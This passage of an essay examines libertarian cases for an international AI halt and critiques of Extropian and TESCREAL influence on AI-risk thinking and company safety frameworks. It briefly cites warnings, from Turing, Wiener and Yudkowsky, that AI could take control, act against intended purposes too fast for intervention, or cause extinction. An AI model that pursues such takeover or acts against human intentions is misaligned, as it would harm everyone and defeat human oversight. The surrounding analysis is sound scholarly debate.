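Yudkowsky's argument for a halt uses a principle that most libertarians accept, that people may use force to defend themselves against those who start it. In the 2026 essay he compares three kinds of product. If a product endangers only willing customers, the state should normally stay out. If it harms people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can make different rules and people can choose where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, they can't avoid it by refusing to buy it or by moving, so countries need a treaty. He puts superintelligence in the last group, so on this view the treaty defends everyone else against force that the developer started.

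A libertarian still has to decide how much risk justifies a ban, since driving also endangers people who have not agreed to it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick thought that people may forbid an epileptic to drive, although he might never have hurt anyone, but should compensate him for the disadvantage. They would owe nothing to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette on unwilling people. If AGI has a high chance of killing everyone, building it resembles the roulette. If the chance is small and the benefits are large, developers and patients waiting for cures have a better claim to compensation, which makes a halt expensive.

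Enforcement is harder to defend. A strike on a datacentre could kill cleaners and guards who had no say in building an AI, and nuclear retaliation could kill millions of other uninvolved people. Yudkowsky accepts that law rests on force, but he distinguishes predictable force, which people can avoid by obeying a known rule, from violence that anyone might commit at any time. He rejects private violence against AI companies, partly because he thinks it would not work. If someone attacked one company, the others would carry on, so only a rule that applied everywhere could help. One reader of the essay agreed that punishment should be predictable but denied that this favours states, arguing that Parliament was defending established rules when it fought King Charles I. An anarcho-capitalist could say the same, though it is hard to see how competing protection firms would agree on which datacentres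 to destroy.

Other libertarians think that whoever enforces a worldwide halt would be a greater danger than AI. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, opens its case for decentralised safety with James Madison's warning that a government must be able to control the governed and also "oblige it to control itself". Bryan Caplan had developed the worry in "The Totalitarian Threat", which appeared in the same 2008 book as Yudkowsky's chapter. He argued that totalitarian states have weakened partly because their people and leaders could see that life was better elsewhere. A totalitarian world government might last because there would be no rival states to compare it with. He estimated a 5% chance that one would arise within a thousand years and then survive for at least another thousand.

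Yudkowsky answers that governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without making everyone obey the International Atomic Energy Agency every day. Hardly anyone would notice a law against smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips into a secret datacentre. This is persuasive for the first years of a halt, but his plan lowers the limit on computing power as methods improve. If the number of chips needed to build a dangerous model halved every year, a limit of 10,000 would have to fall to about ten within a decade, and inspectors would then need to search offices and homes. He and Soares would slow these improvements by banning publication of the research behind them, which most libertarians would consider censorship.

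No major government has ordered a halt to AI development, and no treaty limits how capable an AI may be. In late 2026, the European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models and restrict their access to its market. In the United States, six companies have promised the White House that they will have internal safety teams and outside auditors, as Reuters reported in December.

A libertarian can therefore consistently support a halt, but only by believing that the risk is large, that no milder measure would be enough, and that the enforcer could control chips without coming to control everything else. More, Metzger and Hanson do not share these factual beliefs.

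## Does libertarian ancestry discredit ideas about AI risk?

More, Metzger and Yudkowsky now disagree about almost everything to do with AI, but several historians and critics think their shared background matters more than the quarrel. In the most sweeping version of this history, the Extropians' heirs founded the AI companies, wrote the warnings about them and decided which dangers deserved attention. A reader who distrusts Extropian politics might then distrust all of it. Critics often run together four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

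1. The same people belonged to the Extropians and to later AI groups. Mailing lists, conference programmes and staff lists can establish this.
2. Later writers borrowed Extropian ideas. This takes an acknowledgement or a close match, and a check that the idea wasn't available elsewhere.
3. People build AGI, or warn about it, for Extropian motives. This takes their own statements, and some reason to think they would otherwise have acted differently.
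4. Their conclusions about AI are false. This takes evidence about AI.

### Critics from 1995 onwards

Criticism of this kind is older than the AI companies. *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) described a West Coast ideology that combined the hippies' dislike of authority with the free-market economics of the New Right. Its adherents expected computers, supplied by the market, to set everyone free. *The Californian Ideology Revisited* (Uluorta and Quill, 2022) argues that technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change, held these contradictory elements together.

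Barbrook and Cameron also used historical evidence against the belief that private enterprise had built the computer industry alone. The British government had paid for much of Charles Babbage's work on mechanical computers, and the American military had paid for the beginnings of the internet. This is a sound way to refute a belief, because the evidence is equally good whatever the believers' politics.

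In the 2000s the rhetorician Dale Carrico attacked what he called "superlative" talk about technology. He thought transhumanists turned political questions, such as who would control new machines and who would benefit, into promises of superintelligence, immortality and unlimited wealth. He also blamed the Extropians for libertarian and Randian dogmatism among transhumanists. A reader who worried about AI replied that he didn't share those ideologies, and that attacks on them were therefore irrelevant to his forecast. The same reader told another of Carrico's readers that he wanted to separate disagreements about technology from disagreements about values.

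Hughes, a democratic socialist, wanted transhumanists to give up libertarianism but keep their hopes for technology, which makes sense only if those hopes can be separated from libertarianism. He later defended transhumanism against critics to his left in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", written with the researcher Eli Sennesh. They made their case again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

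TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is a hope that humanity and its machines will spread through the universe. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. The philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym while working with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that the drive to build AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.

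### Who belonged to what

There is good evidence that these movements shared members. Long before anyone coined the acronym TESCREAL, Maisonneuve (2010) reported that SL4's early subscribers included transhumanists and Extropians. Torres's *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* adds later connections, such as the offices that the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran at Oxford, shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Evans (2023), in *Extropia's Children Redux*, follows the old mailing list's influence into cryptocurrency, effective altruism and the anti-democratic movement called neoreaction.

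It is less clear who counts as a "TESCREAList". Torres's Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, first applies the word to people who endorse most or all of the seven ideologies, then to anyone "linked to more than one". The looser definition would once have covered Torres, a former longtermist who told Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, about having been "a sort of transhumanist". In the later LessWrong essay, Torres limits the term to people who believe that we ought to create a posthuman species. This definition is better because it depends on a person's beliefs rather than their associations.

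Torres also writes there that "nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist". A reader guessed that the figure was 5–10% of adults. If Torres is right, transhumanism cannot explain why some people in Silicon Valley founded AGI companies while others founded different kinds of companies. If the reader is right, it might, but a researcher would have to show that transhumanism was more common among AGI founders than among other founders. A list of well-connected people cannot show that, because they were chosen for their connections.

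### Which ideas came from the Extropians

Left-wing scientists hoped to redesign humanity before libertarians did. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* starts its history with two British scientists of the 1920s, the socialist geneticist J.B.S. Haldane and the Marxist crystallographer J.D. Bernal. Haldane expected people to grow embryos outside the womb. Bernal imagined humans who would spend a youth of 60 to 120 years on "dancing, poetry and lovemaking" before receiving mechanical senses and limbs. Both thought redesigning humanity would require abolishing capitalism. Max More kept much of their ambition but replaced their planning with the market, drawing on Hayek and Rand.

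In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), Apolline Taillandier distinguishes three versions of the posthuman future. One depends on the unlimited freedom of the individual, another on the market's ability to organise knowledge, and the third on adding up everyone's interests over the long term. She calls all three liberal, but they partly conflict. Miller and Drexler's computer market clearly resembles the second. Yudkowsky's plan to combine humanity's wishes is closer to the third, and he proposed it after he had begun to doubt the first.

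The idea of existential risk, a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, broke with Extropian politics. According to Bell and Taillandier, Bostrom argued that people cannot learn from extinction by trial and error, the method More relied on, and that markets were unlikely to pay for preventing it. In 2002 he wrote that the need to prevent extinction could override national sovereignty. Bostrom did share with earlier transhumanists, including the socialists, a readiness to give experts a leading role. Bell and Taillandier find this reliance on elites in almost every version of transhumanism, so libertarianism cannot be its source.

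People worried about AI risk before AI safety was an organised field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to philosophers like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which is roughly right, but Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would eventually take control. In 1960, four years before Max More was born, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* that a machine might act too fast for anyone to intervene. He wrote that people had therefore better make sure its purpose was "the purpose which we really desire", which is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem.

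In his 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. At the time he thought human survival depended on building one soon. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. Vinge built on Good's argument, and the Extropians read Vinge, so the idea did not originate with them.

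The clearest example of an idea taken from Rand concerns how to build a mind, not whether it would be dangerous. In 2005 Voss told The Atlasphere, a website for Rand's admirers, that her theory of knowledge had inspired crucial parts of his theory of intelligence. But even he rejected her view that free choices have no prior causes, because it would make human-level AI impossible.

### Profit, eugenics and a posthuman future

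Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want to make money, but says the seven ideologies are equally important in explaining the race to AGI. This is plausible for the founding of DeepMind. Legg spoke at the Singularity Institute's conferences, and the company found an early investor through one of them. Without the circle around the institute, DeepMind might have started later or not at all.

It is harder to show that nobody would have pursued AGI without the Extropians. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek after a career in computerised trading, has named AGI as his goal. He may have been following OpenAI, in which case the Extropians could still have started the race indirectly, but by then a competitor could join it without sharing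 their hopes.

Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, suspects that effective altruists turned transhumanist optimism into talk of safety as a strategy, while still promoting the technologies they warned about. This fits people who fund safety research and also invest in AI companies better than it fits Yudkowsky's current position, since a company could hardly profit from a worldwide halt. Torres replies that Yudkowsky wants superintelligence too, once somebody can align it, and that he differs from the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon mainly in wanting it to share human values.

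In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan compares Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen to a Democrat and a Republican. Both parties believe in elections and free speech. A medieval peasant would need to know this to follow their arguments, but he could not infer from it how either party votes on taxes. Brennan thinks Torres often confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of the people in it.

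Some evidence supports the claim about eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Haldane supported selective breeding, although he accused mainstream eugenicists of using outdated biology to justify class and racial inequality. In the 1990s Bostrom sent the Extropians a racist message about intelligence. He apologised in 2023, but Torres thought he had not withdrawn the claim.

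These facts show that some influential people held eugenic or racist views, but not that such views are why companies build AGI or why their products discriminate. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that classified people's sex from photographs. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These programs were not attempts to build AGI, and unrepresentative training photographs could explain much of the gap. The study does support another of Gebru and Torres's conclusions, that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, because Gebru and Buolamwini had to know what counted as a correct answer to measure the errors.

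### When an origin counts against a belief

Extropian ancestry does not make a belief false. More's view that AGI will probably not kill everyone and Yudkowsky's view that it probably will both have that ancestry, and one of them must be right. Finding out which requires studying the AI systems themselves.

An idea's ancestry can still remove a reason for believing it. If a person would have held a belief whatever the facts were, their holding it is no evidence that it is true, though it may be, just as a stopped clock may show the correct time. By Yudkowsky's own account, his upbringing made him hostile to anyone who said that technology had risks, so it counts against his confidence as a teenager. It explains his later alarm less well, because he had grown up expecting never to die, as Torres told Sirius, and he lost that hope when he became alarmed. Other biases could have pushed him towards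 alarm, such as the satisfaction of trying to save the world. But his published arguments do not depend on his sincerity, and readers can check them.

The origins of these ideas matter more to readers who cannot check the arguments and have to count experts instead. Suppose ten experts each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. If all ten judge independently and agree, the chance that they are right is about 98%. If nine of them copied the tenth, the chance is still 60%. Agreement within a close community might therefore seem more convincing than it should. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who found that AI safety researchers form close networks, share jargon, rely heavily on trust and risk all thinking alike.

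Some of the people alarmed about AI come from outside that community. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes an unusually wide range of signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural networks who had just left Google. Hinton told the *Guardian* that month that he was a socialist. He gave a technical reason for changing his mind: many copies of a digital model can share what each one learns, which human brains cannot do. The same study notes that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, presented the warning as the view of experts in general without mentioning the deep divisions among them. Given those divisions, the signatures are poor evidence of a consensus, though they strongly suggest that the worry has spread beyond the Extropians'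 heirs.

Torres also calls TESCREALism a secular religion, with AGI as its god and uploading as its eternal life. *The Great Idolatry*, a reply on Substack, asks why people who usually tolerate religion should dismiss this one belief for resembling it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the critics' method to their own views, tracing their attacks on belief in progress to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. If a belief's ancestry were enough to refute it, the critics' own position would fail too.

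The science journalist Adam Becker attacks the conclusions more directly in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He dismisses superintelligent AI as a fantasy, and argues that humanity's worst problems are mostly social and that "Technology can't heal the world". In a hostile review, *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) accuses Becker of contradicting himself by also demanding heavy regulation of the companies that pursue superintelligence. The two positions are consistent if the regulation is meant to prevent other harms, since a company pursuing an impossible goal can still use up a town's electricity or put an unreliable product into a hospital.

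Ćirković, who edited a book on global catastrophes with Bostrom, makes the mistake he complains of when he suggests that a foundation grant compromises Becker. He also argues that new forms of life need not wipe out old ones, since bacteria survived the evolution of more complex cells, but Neanderthals did not survive the spread of modern humans. Neither example settles how an AI would behave, but both are relevant to that question, unlike a grant or a mailing list.

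### Which dangers went unstudied

The critics' best answer is that ancestry influenced which questions people asked. A libertarian who sees the state as the main source of coercion may not closely examine a company's power over its workers or customers, because he regards those dealings as voluntary. Critical Posthumanism similarly argues that transhumanists stress each person's freedom to change his own body, and so avoid asking whose idea of human enhancement will prevail. Thomas (2025), in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, adds that people who claim to be neither left nor right, but "up", still make a political choice when they treat technological progress as an imperative.

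The results are visible in how researchers define their field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) finds that many definitions of AI safety cover only or mainly catastrophes. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines the safety frameworks of leading AI companies. Under these frameworks, if a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon, the company must add certain safeguards before going further. A hiring program that consistently rejects Black applicants at a slightly higher rate may never trigger such a requirement. The paper connects this gap to the TESCREAL ideologies and their roots in eugenics.

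Commercial interest explains at least as well as ideology why a company would leave its own market power, or the jobs it hopes to automate, off a list of dangers that would oblige it to stop. Meta, for example, has a different background. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was well known for ridiculing fears of extinction, yet the framework Meta published in 2025 also concentrated on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. Meta may have copied the format from its rivals, so this example doesn't rule out an Extropian influence, but it does show that a company can leave out the same harms without sharing the beliefs.

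Ancestry more plausibly explains what individual researchers chose to study. When Hibbard warned in 2003 that wealthy organisations would control AI, Yudkowsky answered mostly with arguments about accidents. But others in the same circle did discuss work and money. Hanson wrote in the 1990s about machines driving down wages, and Moravec proposed pensions for everyone. They had no organisation devoted to these subjects, and Yudkowsky's institute had a different focus.

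Researchers outside that circle also had blind spots shaped by their history. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic who attended a meeting on self-improving AI in October 2026, describes other academics there as reluctant to speculate. The paper traces this reluctance to the "AI winters", periods when the field had lost its reputation by promising too much. Their caution kept them from making rash forecasts, but it also left the study of extreme risks largely to people who did not mind sounding foolish.

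Once researchers have divided a subject in this way, the division can outlast its causes. *Mind the Gap!* analysed 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. If the two groups were equally large and people chose partners at random, about half of collaborations would stay within one group. A young researcher who joins either side may adopt its list of dangers without having heard of the Extropians.

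Such a bias is a reason to study the risks people neglected, but not to dismiss the ones they studied, because it doesn't change how large those risks are. Society still has to divide its resources among all these risks, and Brennan thinks the real dispute between Torres and longtermists is about facts such as how likely AI is to cause extinction. Brennan is mostly right. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive means about 82 million expected deaths, which is enough to worry people who give no weight to future generations. At one chance in a billion, the figure is about eight, and only someone who does give them weight would still put AI first. So the weight given to future generations matters much less if the risk is anywhere near what Legg or Hinton has suggested.

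A person can worry about both lists of dangers, as Wiener did. In 1949, eleven years before his article on machines with the wrong purposes, he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers. He warned that automatic factories would put large numbers of people out of work, and offered to help the union prepare.
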